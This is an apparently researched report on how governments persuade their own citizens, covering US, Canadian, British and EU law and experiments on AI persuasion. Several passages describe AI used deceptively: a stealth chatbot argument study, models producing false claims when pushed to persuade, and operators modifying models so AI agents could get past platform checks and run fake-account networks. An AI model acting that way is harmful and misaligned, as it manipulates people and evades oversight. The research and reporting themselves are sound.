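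*The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021* (Boudreau, 2022) traces the longer project behind the pandemic plan, an attempt to plan public affairs, psychological operations and other influence work together, for audiences abroad "or at home". Boudreau, a retired colonel and former senior military public affairs officer, wants a joint capability that is better governed, and faults the project for lacking a clear policy on what was allowed overseas and what was allowed in Canada. He also reports that senior public affairs officers attacked journalists and other critics online, with the silent approval of their leaders. These attacks, which needed no secret directive, may be the clearest example of persuasion of Canadians in the whole affair.

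The project ended because the *Ottawa Citizen* reported on 2 November 2020 that the military wanted a new organisation to influence Canadians. A spokesperson for the defence minister denied the report, and three days later Vance closed the group responsible. The department's leaders eventually judged the project "incompatible" with government communications policy. They told selected journalists in June 2021, on the day Parliament left for the summer.

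Outside review of the military's online collection came late. NSIRA's *Department of National Defence's Open source intelligence (2021)* lists a review of it as cancelled, but the agency did report on the subject in November 2026, mainly covering 2022 to 2025. According to The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (2026), the agency found that the military may lawfully collect public information online but does not systematically record which approved operation each search serves. It also confirmed that the pandemic collection had included personal information not directly related to the collection's purpose. Wesley Wark, a national security specialist, told CBC that the "legal vacuum" remains because the government has not acted on a parliamentary committee's 2020 call for a law on defence intelligence.

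In the clearest case, the Dutch army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, set up in March 2020, wrote reports on protest groups and disinformation in the Netherlands and shared them outside the army. The newspaper *NRC* revealed this in November, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, stopped the centre's information gathering that month. There is no public evidence that the centre sent messages to anyone.

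Separating monitoring from persuasion is fair to the soldiers involved, but persuasion campaigns also begin with monitoring. Staff in Toronto would have needed another team, more money and a new order to start answering the people whose posts they read. The software that SOCOM wants would both scrape a discussion and reply to it. With such a system, changing a single permission setting could be enough to go from watching citizens to persuading them, so an order to stop should include removing that permission.

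### Making the line hold

Congress could judge hidden operations by their foreseeable reach as well as their purpose. An operation would be unlawful if its planners should have expected it to reach a substantial number of Americans and did not take reasonable steps to prevent that. FitzGerald's excuse would then fail, because knowing that fallout was inevitable would count against him. The steps could be simple, such as excluding the United States when buying advertisements, avoiding English where another language would do, and staying away from questions that Congress is about to decide.

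Setting the threshold is difficult. Colby's standard of no risk at all would end hidden persuasion online. Supporters of open, attributed persuasion would welcome that, but Congress has shown no sign of wanting it. A looser standard would let operators underestimate the risk. It would also cut them off from some legitimate audiences, since English is the natural language for reaching many people in Nigeria or the Philippines. Still, a commander or review board could question a written forecast beforehand, and an inspector could later compare it with the outcome.

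That comparison requires measurement. Advertising platforms can report an audience by country, and a website's owner can count its American visitors. The annual report on MISO plans could include both figures. Staff could also ask the main chatbots the same questions before and after a campaign, in English and in the target language, to see whether its claims had appeared in the answers. This would be inexpensive, though the answers might change for other reasons.

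After the pandemic cases, the danger of measuring audiences is obvious. A military unit that tries to learn which Americans saw its messages, and what they thought, is monitoring citizens. NSIRA found that Canada's forces had not evaluated 15 data suppliers that specialise in information about individuals, which shows how easily a request for audience figures could also bring in personal information. Overseers should ask for totals by country and forbid the collection of names or posts. Sending the totals to an inspector outside the department would be safer than sending them to the unit itself.

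When a message aimed abroad reaches citizens at home, somebody has to correct it. The CIA failed to do this well during the Cold War. It told a senior official at each of the major American dailies that it controlled the two European news services. This may have kept some stories out of the papers, but it didn't inform readers, and it made editors keep the agency's secret. A better start would be to extend the existing duty to report leaks, so that the defence committees also heard promptly when a hidden operation's claims entered American news or politics. Had such a rule covered the CIA in 1974, Congress would have been told who was helping to pay for the magazine its members received.

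Public correction is slower and less certain. The Pentagon's admission about its vaccine messages came almost three years after they ended. If a claim was false, the government should say so openly, even if that ends the operation. If it was true but unattributed, naming the source may be enough. Deleting the original page will stop a chatbot from finding it in a search, but will not remove it from a model already trained on it, or from the memory of a reader who took it for a neighbour's opinion.

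## What restrains a government that persuades its own citizens?

Much of the persuasion that governments aim at their own citizens is useful. People need to hear about floods, vaccines and tax deadlines, and voters expect ministers to defend their policies. But officials can use the same budgets to praise whoever is in power, or to pay for messages whose source is hidden. In the United States, the main legal limit is a restriction on agency spending, which works much better against messages with a hidden source than against those the government openly puts its name to.

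### The publicity or propaganda rule

Congress has put a version of this rule in its spending laws since 1951. *Trump's taxpayer-funded propaganda ads violate multiple federal laws*, a complaint from the ethics watchdog CREW, quotes the current version, which bars agencies from using any appropriation, "directly or indirectly", for "publicity or propaganda purposes" within the United States that Congress has not authorised. The ban covers payments to contractors.

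Congress never defined "publicity or propaganda", so GAO has worked out a meaning case by case, usually after a member of Congress complains. It lets agencies explain and defend their policies, but objects to three kinds of material:

- **Self-aggrandisement:** publicity that inflates the importance of an agency, its officials or its activities.
- **Purely partisan material:** messages designed to help a party or candidate, with no connection to the agency's official work.
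- **Covert propaganda:** material an agency prepares or pays for whose government source is hidden from the audience.

An agency can break the first two limits while speaking openly, but GAO gives the agency the benefit of the doubt if it can point to a reasonable official purpose. In March 2004 GAO reviewed a flyer and advertisements for the Bush administration's new Medicare drug benefit and found notable omissions but no violation. Covert propaganda is easier to prove because GAO needs to establish only who made the message and whether the audience could tell.

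The rule also depends on spending. During the Iraq war the Pentagon gave private briefings to retired officers who then appeared on television as independent analysts. In 2009 GAO found no violation, because it had no evidence that the department had paid the officers for favourable comments.

### What follows from a violation

An agency that spends money on something Congress has forbidden breaches the Antideficiency Act, because the law treats it as having spent money it did not have. Its head must report the breach to the president and Congress. Staff can face discipline, and anyone who breaks the act knowingly and wilfully can go to prison for up to two years. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted under the act for propaganda.

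GAO cannot impose any of this because it belongs to the legislative branch and Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO therefore issues opinions, and when the Justice Department disagrees, executive agencies follow the Justice Department. A congressional committee can act on GAO's opinion by cutting a budget or changing the law, but it may choose not to.

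A recent dispute over spending cuts shows how little effect a GAO opinion may have. In September 2026 President Trump cancelled $810 million of funding so late in the fiscal year that Congress had little time to respond. *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that GAO had already called that method unlawful and wrote to congressional leaders to repeat the finding. GAO has more power over spending cuts than over propaganda, because a statute lets it sue to release money that a president unlawfully withholds.

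### GAO's decisions of 1987, 2005 and 2015

In 1983 the Reagan administration set up the Office of Public Diplomacy for Latin America and the Caribbean in the State Department to win support for the president's Central American policy, including aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In March 1985 *The Wall Street Journal* published an opinion article about Nicaragua's armed forces by John Guilmartin, a history professor. Readers did not learn that he was a paid consultant to the office or that its staff had helped him prepare the article. An official called it "white propaganda" in a memo to the White House, although that term usually means propaganda whose source is identified.

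GAO concluded in September 1987 that the office had engaged in prohibited covert propaganda. The office closed soon afterwards, but the Iran-Contra scandal had already discredited it. By then, Congress had held several of the votes on Contra aid that the office had hoped to influence.

The 2005 decisions concerned video news releases, ready-made television reports that stations could broadcast unchanged. GAO had found in 2004 that the government's Medicare segments did not tell viewers who had made them (Falconer, 2026, *White House defends taxpayer-funded Trump ad Democrats want pulled*). In January 2005 it reached the same conclusion about anti-drug reports from the White House drug policy office, some of them narrated by a person who sounded like a journalist. GAO held that it was not enough for the stations to know where the tapes came from, because viewers did not know.

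The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds executive agencies, disagreed, advising that the rule did not apply to purely informative material, even if its source was hidden. In March 2005 the White House budget office told agencies to follow that advice. Congress responded two months later by requiring any ready-made news story from an executive agency to carry a clear notice of its source within the story, and it has renewed the requirement since. This is the only dispute described here that produced a new legal duty.

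In a second decision that September, GAO found that the Education Department had engaged in covert propaganda. The department had paid the commentator Armstrong Williams, through a public relations firm, to promote its school reforms, and he had not told his audience. GAO also objected that the department had paid for an analysis of whether news stories portrayed the Republican Party as committed to education, which could serve only a partisan purpose. Williams later agreed to pay back $34,000 of the roughly $240,000 at stake.

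In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted support for a new rule on water pollution. It wrote a short message in favour of clean water and asked supporters to sign up to Thunderclap, a service that posted the message from all their social media accounts at once. About 980 people joined, and together they had about 1.8 million followers. EPA's name was on the sign-up page, but the followers saw only a friend praising the agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) ruled in December 2015 that the campaign was covert propaganda. EPA disagreed, the decision did not affect the pollution rule, and Congress created no new disclosure duty.

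The EPA decision is the most useful precedent for AI. GAO judged the message as the final reader saw it, so an agency could not comply by identifying itself only at an earlier stage. The same reasoning would apply if officials used a language model to write a different post for each of a thousand supporters to publish as their own. But those posts would be much harder to trace to one author than the posts in the EPA case, which were identical and published at the same time.

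### The 2026 advertisements

On 23 September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections, television channels began showing advertisements that praised President Trump and ended with the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government". One set his promise to defeat communism, socialism and Marxism to a song called "Love Me".

The money came from the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had given the department's border agency funds that it could use, among other things, to commemorate border security work, for example with a memorial or an award ceremony. Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026) reports that the White House budget office approved an increase in this fund from $500,000 to $20.5 million on the day it received the request. ABC News' *Pro-Trump ad campaign was financed by DHS* (2026) describes contract data showing that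 an advertising agency received a $20 million contract on 20 September. The tracking firm AdImpact estimated that at least $10.1 million had been spent on airtime by 5 October.

The White House called the advertisements public service announcements and compared them to earlier campaigns on Medicare, drugs and COVID vaccines. Officials argued that the advertisements were not political because Trump was not on the ballot and viewers were not asked to do anything. *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* (Gore, Farley and Robertson, 2026) quotes legal experts who thought they were political messages meant to influence the midterms. The comparison with the vaccine campaign is weak because its viewers could go and get vaccinated, whereas these advertisements did not help anyone use a government service.

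Some of the objections came from the president's own party. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, liked the message but said taxpayers should not pay for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump taxpayer-funded TV ads* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked the Senate to adopt without a vote a resolution against the spending, but one Republican, Cynthia Lummis, objected and blocked it. Vice President Vance defended the advertisements by pointing to earlier government publicity for the Affordable Care Act. On 5 October Trump said he would pay for the advertisements with his own money and money raised for MAGA Inc., his main political action committee.

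Complaints went to nearly every available watchdog. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin, Rep. Whitesides Demand Watchdog Probes* (2026) announced a request for investigations by GAO and the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces limits on federal employees' political activity. CREW complained to Homeland Security's inspector general. California's attorney general and the campaign group Public Citizen also filed complaints. GAO does not appear to have published a decision by early December.

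The courts moved faster. Common Cause, a watchdog group, sued in New York with two labour unions and a Democratic candidate for the Alabama legislature, and the Democratic National Committee sued in Washington. On 11 October Judge Jennifer Rochon in New York ordered the government to cancel any remaining commercials (Johnson, *Judge orders the Trump administration to cancel taxpayer-funded promotional TV ads*, 2026). The department had said its campaign would end that day anyway. Two of the advertisements still ran hundreds of times after the judge's deadline, according to a CNN report summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026). The Justice Department apologised and said Homeland Security had learned of the order late.

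On 28 October Judge Loren AliKhan in Washington froze the $20 million and blocked five advertisements, finding that the DNC was likely to win its claim that the spending was unlawful. Two days later Rochon ordered the government to remove three videos from its websites and social media accounts. In one of them, Trump promised every American $5,000 if Republicans won and predicted an economic depression if Democrats did. According to *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms* (Mollman, 2026), Rochon called the three videos "purely partisan" but declined to block several others. The White House called her order "lawless".

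After the election both judges refused to keep the bans in place. Rochon ruled on 20 November that the plaintiffs had not shown the imminent and irreparable harm that a longer order required. AliKhan agreed five days later in the DNC's case. The DNC had argued that campaigns never really stop, and she replied that this argument would entitle it to emergency orders "in perpetuity". ABC News' *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads* (2026) reported that the DNC had failed to show that it was likely to win. But AliKhan wrote in a footnote, quoted by Raw Story, that nothing in her ruling should cast doubt on the DNC's likelihood of success. Neither court has given a final judgment, and the parties in Washington must propose next steps by 9 December.

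Two federal judges have found that openly labelled advertisements probably broke the rule. This is significant because GAO has mostly enforced the rule against hidden material. US courts seldom let people sue merely because they are taxpayers. Hausmann, in *Trump propaganda ads funded by taxpayers to stop, DHS says*, reports that the government argued the plaintiffs had no right to sue because they were not competing "in the same arena" as Trump. A political party can say that advertisements before an election harm its candidates, but it is less clear who could sue over a government campaign in favour of a tariff or a war.

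The main press reports on the advertisements do not mention AI, so there is no basis for assuming their makers used it. The advertisements used footage of Trump's speeches, and one was nearly identical to an advertisement from his 2024 campaign.

### AI media on official accounts

In January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, after a protest at a Minnesota church. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest. The official White House account later posted a realistic version altered with AI to show Levy Armstrong crying. When people objected, a White House communications official replied that the "memes will continue", according to the Associated Press's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026). David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that calling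 the image a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke.

None of GAO's three categories deals with this well. The government did not hide that it was the source, so the image was not covert propaganda. The image might count as partisan, but GAO would probably accept that publicising an arrest is official business. GAO's categories also do not depend on whether a message is true. Levy Armstrong would have difficulty suing the government for libel, because the statute that allows most injury claims against the United States excludes libel. The government can therefore publish a false picture of a citizen and face little legal risk beyond a fair-trial argument in her criminal case.

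In the same month, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Department of Homeland Security used AI video tools from Google and Adobe to make and edit material for the public. The report relied on the department's own inventory of AI systems, which put the number of licences for the tools between 100 and 1,000. The inventory did not identify which published videos were made with the tools, so it shows that the department can easily make such videos but not how often it does.

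The low cost of these tools could weaken a rule that depends on spending. In the New York case, the Justice Department argued that White House staff had made the videos on their ordinary salaries, so there had been "no diversion of appropriated funds". AliKhan was "doubtful" about a similar argument in Washington, with good reason, since Congress also appropriates the money for salaries. GAO applied the rule to EPA's campaign even though the campaign cost little beyond staff time. But if a higher court accepted the argument, a few employees with a video generator and a popular official account could run a national campaign outside the rule. A video that two people made in an afternoon would also leave very few records for others to find, unlike Homeland Security's advertisements, which left a contract, a budget request and airtime records.

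### Britain's hidden counter-extremism campaigns

Britain shows what can happen without a legal ban on covert propaganda at home. In 2007 the Home Office set up the Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) to counter extremism. *The Guardian* revealed in 2016 that RICU had paid a communications company, Breakthrough Media, to produce films, websites, leaflets and social media pages aimed largely at young British Muslims. Many appeared under the names of community groups. One campaign, Help for Syria, advised people on donating safely to refugees. It sent leaflets to 760,000 homes, and its staff talked to thousands of students, who did not know that the government was behind it. Years before generative AI, RICU described its work as operating "at an industrial scale and pace".

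The Home Office said it was proud to support groups that opposed extremism. Its supporters argued that the groups would lose credibility, and perhaps put their members in danger, if people knew about the money. The risk to members was a serious consideration, and much of the advice was probably sensible. But the groups would lose credibility only if the source mattered to the audience, which is the core of the moral case for attribution. The secrecy also harmed honest groups, because after the story appeared, any Muslim organisation that criticised extremism could be suspected of working for the Home Office.

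Under the US rule, GAO would probably have treated much of this as covert propaganda, as it did the payments to Armstrong Williams. Britain relies mainly on guidance, which tells government communicators to be objective and avoid party politics. RICU's campaigns did not promote a party, so the guidance offered little protection against them. British broadcasting law is stricter than American law in that it bans political advertising on television and radio. It exempts government advertisements "of a public service nature", but regulators might well have refused that exemption to the "Love Me" advertisement. The ban does not cover leaflets or websites.

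Parliament can look at RICU's files through the Intelligence and Security Committee, which can examine the part of the Home Office that includes RICU. RICU is therefore easier to oversee than the technology department's online information team, but the people who received the leaflets still had to learn about it from a newspaper.

### What the European labelling rules reach

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work to disclose that AI made or altered it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers public authorities as well as companies. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes altered pictures of real people that falsely appear authentic, so it would cover the Levy Armstrong image. EU legislators gave the makers of existing AI systems a little longer to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks.

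The act treats text more leniently. A publisher must disclose that AI wrote a text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry would not have to label AI-written articles that it checked before publication, but it would have to disclose the use of AI if an automated system answered thousands of citizens without such a check. This gives officials a modest incentive to keep human review.

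These labels show how a message was made, not who paid for it. Since RICU's campaigns used human writers and film-makers, the act would have required nothing of them. A government video could comply by carrying the words "made with AI" without naming the ministry behind it.

The act also excludes AI systems to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever organisation uses them. A tourism office could not rely on this exclusion, but an interior ministry that generated videos to discourage extremist recruitment might, because governments commonly describe that work as national security. The word "exclusively" should limit the ministry's claim if the campaign also serves ordinary political ends. However, the ministry would usually be the first to decide whether the exclusion applies, and a citizen could not challenge that decision without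 knowing that the video came from the ministry. Each member state also decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. It calls for measures to identify AI-generated content and to protect democratic processes. However, governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence entirely. Activities excluded on security grounds must still respect international law and democratic institutions. That condition would support a strong objection to hidden persuasion at home, but the convention does not create a court to hear it.

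### Are elections a sufficient check on open government speech?

The Supreme Court said in the beef advertising case that citizens who dislike what their government says can vote it out. The 2026 advertisements are a good test of this, because every viewer could see who had paid. That openness helped, since senators were arguing about the advertisements within a week, while the public waited four years to learn about the Pentagon's messages on Chinese vaccines.

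But the advertisements were timed to run just before an election, and if they worked, they changed the votes that were supposed to punish the government for running them. Voters who objected also could not vote against Trump directly. He was not on the ballot, as the White House pointed out, and the Constitution bars him from another term. Someone who liked a Republican candidate's tax policy but disliked the president's advertisements had one vote to express both opinions.

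The timing is difficult for courts too. A challenge before an election has to move very quickly, and afterwards a judge may find no urgent harm left to prevent. Rochon recognised this problem, finding the claims "capable of repetition but evading review", but she declined to extend the ban. Bauer (2026), who was White House counsel under President Obama, wrote *The Illegality of Trump’s Taxpayer-Funded “Public Service Announcements”* before the lawsuits and expected any consequences to depend on Congress. The courts did more than he predicted, but about half of the $20 million had gone on airtime before the first order.

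Elections are therefore a real but insufficient check, and they are weakest just before people vote. Advance review would fill the gap better. Under a 2004 Ontario law, the province's auditor general had to review most government advertisements before they ran and reject partisan ones. In 2015 the government narrowed the definition of "partisan", and the auditor complained that the office had become a rubber stamp. Even the narrower definition covered advertisements that showed an elected member of the provincial government, so a similar American rule would have stopped most of Trump's advertisements. GAO could give this kind of opinion before an advertisement ran, but its power is limited, so Congress would have to make the release of money depend on another official's approval.

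### Does a label cure the harm?

A label works well when the main problem is concealment. If the video news releases had named the drug policy office on screen, viewers could have allowed for its interests, so the 2005 requirement is a sensible remedy. Labels would also have worked for most of RICU's leaflets, except where naming the government put someone in danger.

People objected to the 2026 advertisements, which were clearly labelled, because the party in power had used public money to promote itself. The label may even have given the advertisements some of the authority of the state. Naming the source also does not correct a falsehood. Everyone could see that the altered arrest photograph came from the White House, and that probably made people more inclined to trust it.

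A label that says an image is fake may not undo the impression the image leaves. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many were still influenced by the confession after being warned that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. The experiment used videos of strangers, so the effect could differ for a politician or an official account. The finding is still a good reason to forbid governments to publish realistic fakes of identifiable citizens without their consent, even if the fakes are labeled.

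Labels also get lost. EPA's name disappeared as soon as its supporters' accounts posted the message, and anyone can cut the last two seconds from a video before sharing it. An agency could reduce the problem by keeping a public archive of everything it publishes, listing each item's cost, intended audience and any use of AI. A reporter or an opponent could then check a suspicious clip against the original, even if the clip no longer had its label.

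## How much does AI add to the reach and effect of state persuasion?

Officers who want fast approval and critics who want a ban both assume that AI-written persuasion works. If it barely changes anyone's mind, a commander loses little by waiting for a lawyer's review, and a hidden campaign risks the government's credibility for little gain. If it works well, fast approval is more valuable, but it is also more important that reviewers can block a campaign.

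The evidence concerns three quantities: how much a campaign produces (output), how many people see it (reach), and how far their opinions move compared with those of similar people who did not see it (change of belief). Output can grow a hundredfold without increasing reach, for example if the accounts that post it have no followers. Experimenters usually guarantee reach by paying people to read or talk, and then measure change of belief. Investigators of real operations can count articles and accounts and sometimes estimate reach, but they hardly ever measure change of belief.

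### From propaganda articles to conversations

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) was an early test, with more than 8,000 American participants. The researchers took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones making the same points. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. The three-point gap between the two versions closed when a person improved the instructions and threw out the weaker drafts. An old model could therefore do most of a propagandist's writing, though it did not produce more persuasive propaganda.

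Later work confirmed that AI-written text can shift opinions on policy. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found this in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversing with an AI nor reading a tailored message was clearly more persuasive than reading a generic one.

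A much larger set of experiments did find an advantage for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with two leading models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

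Personal information helped surprisingly little. Giving the model a participant's views and background added less than half a point on average. The messages tailored to individual critics that SOCOM wanted would therefore probably persuade them only slightly better than a generic argument. (A message built on hacked private data might still frighten them.)

An operator also doesn't need the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best. Using it raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

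The most persuasive settings also produced more inaccurate claims. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of settings, with an estimated effect of 15.9 points.

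The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A commander who insisted on accuracy would therefore probably lose little persuasive effect. The greater danger is that a commander orders a contractor to make the system as persuasive as possible and gets falsehoods that nobody requested.

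### Voters, expert persuaders and petitions

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates changed people's support in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The shifts among opposing voters were larger in Canada and Poland, at around ten points, perhaps because Americans already had such firm opinions of Trump.

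These effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Chatbots arguing for right-wing positions were less accurate (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). An important limitation is that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI was still more persuasive than they were by 4.6 points. No debater or member of the public in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI average.

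AI was more persuasive than human debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Replies to strangers on social media are usually short, so AI may let influence operations post many more of them there without making each one more persuasive than a skilled person's.

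The effects also faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not detect.

A government may want to change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. AI mainly got signatures from people who already agreed with the petition, so an overseer who tracked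 only opinion polls could miss a campaign that was getting sympathisers to act. Signing a petition is easy, so the result may not extend to riskier acts.

| Experiment | Participants | What they experienced | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 76,977 British adults | One conversation, about nine minutes | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36–42 percent of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
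| Lin and colleagues, elections | Over 2,000 in the US experiment, plus Canadians and Poles | One conversation, about six minutes in the US | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters; around ten among opposing voters in Canada and Poland | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | 6,923 people to be persuaded | One or more conversations, about 14 minutes each | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans, among those contacted again | 1.9 points for AI after five to ten months; none detectable for humans |
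| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 British adults | One conversation, about seven minutes | 19.7 points on signing, in the second experiment | Signing is a single act |

### A paid conversation and a passing post

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. The chatbot had their attention for several minutes, and no rival contradicted it. People scrolling through social media haven't agreed to read a post, and the platform may never show it to them. If it does, they can leave after half a second, and the replies underneath may call the post propaganda, as real users did with STOIC's comments.

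Suppose an AI account approaches a million people, and 1 percent of them stay for a nine-minute conversation that moves them by ten points. Average opinion across the million moves by a tenth of a point, and by about half that or less a month later. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but doubling it would shift average opinion as much as doubling the model's persuasive power.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared the two situations in one experiment. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 registered American voters to have at least ten conversations a week with it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

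Even so, after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to users' daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent never encountered it. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

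Rarity does not fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people who received the argument. The hidden mentions were also brief, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. Users rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A single reply from a fake account is much more like that passing mention than like a long conversation, so the hidden result is probably the better guide to most covert campaigns. It is still a rough guide, because Velez and colleagues tested one fairly obscure issue with a deliberately restrained chatbot, and participants knew they were in a study. A state willing to annoy its audience could push harder, but it would also be easier to catch.

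Getting people's attention also costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by conventional campaigning. A million dollars would therefore persuade roughly 13,500 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000, if the campaign could find enough people willing to chat. They thought finding those people was the harder problem, because a campaign can buy more television time far more easily than more conversations. Their estimate may overstate the cost of persuasion by chatbot, because they based the chatbot's instructions largely on training for door-to-door canvassers, and in the British experiments a canvassing style worked worse than a plain instruction to persuade.

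In their experiments, a chatbot that said it was an AI persuaded people just as well as one that claimed to be human. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that telling people a chatbot is politically biased makes it less persuasive. Readers may therefore care more about whose side a message is on than about whether a machine wrote it. If so, naming the ministry behind a message would protect them more than the "made with AI" label that European law requires.

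### What real operations have gained

The clearest measured gain from AI in a real operation is higher output. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models in 2023. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. The experiment could not show how many real readers the site gained or whether it changed their minds.

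*Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), is less positive about quality. It says experts had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated. Campaigns did become faster and larger, but the report's subtitle calls their output "AI slop".

Some operators may be trying to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, explain that Russian operations now mostly have this aim. An opinion survey would miss that kind of success. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 as they moved from social media into Google searches. But a person who searches for a rumour may also find the article that debunks it,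 so a rise in searches is better evidence of attention than of harm.

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts (summarised in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The groups downloaded Chinese models and modified them to get past the platforms' checks on new users. Agents then opened the accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. US officials called this one of the first cases in which agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. Groups elsewhere are therefore already using the kind of automation that SOCOM wanted to buy in 2025.

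The Israeli example is also the best evidence that such a network may achieve little. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to AI agents, which commented on the coming Israeli election both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and that the agents did little to boost engagement. He also said the project was defensive research and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns. A company that denies manipulating voters has a reason to play down its results, but the loss of about nine in ten accounts suggests that getting onto a platform is still a real obstacle.

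On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported on two operations that used ChatGPT. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column by one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", that warned Americans about the war with Iran and appeared in a small Florida newspaper. The Russian operation ran a fake Latin American think-tank that spread anti-Ukraine material, partly through people who did not know whom they were helping (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).

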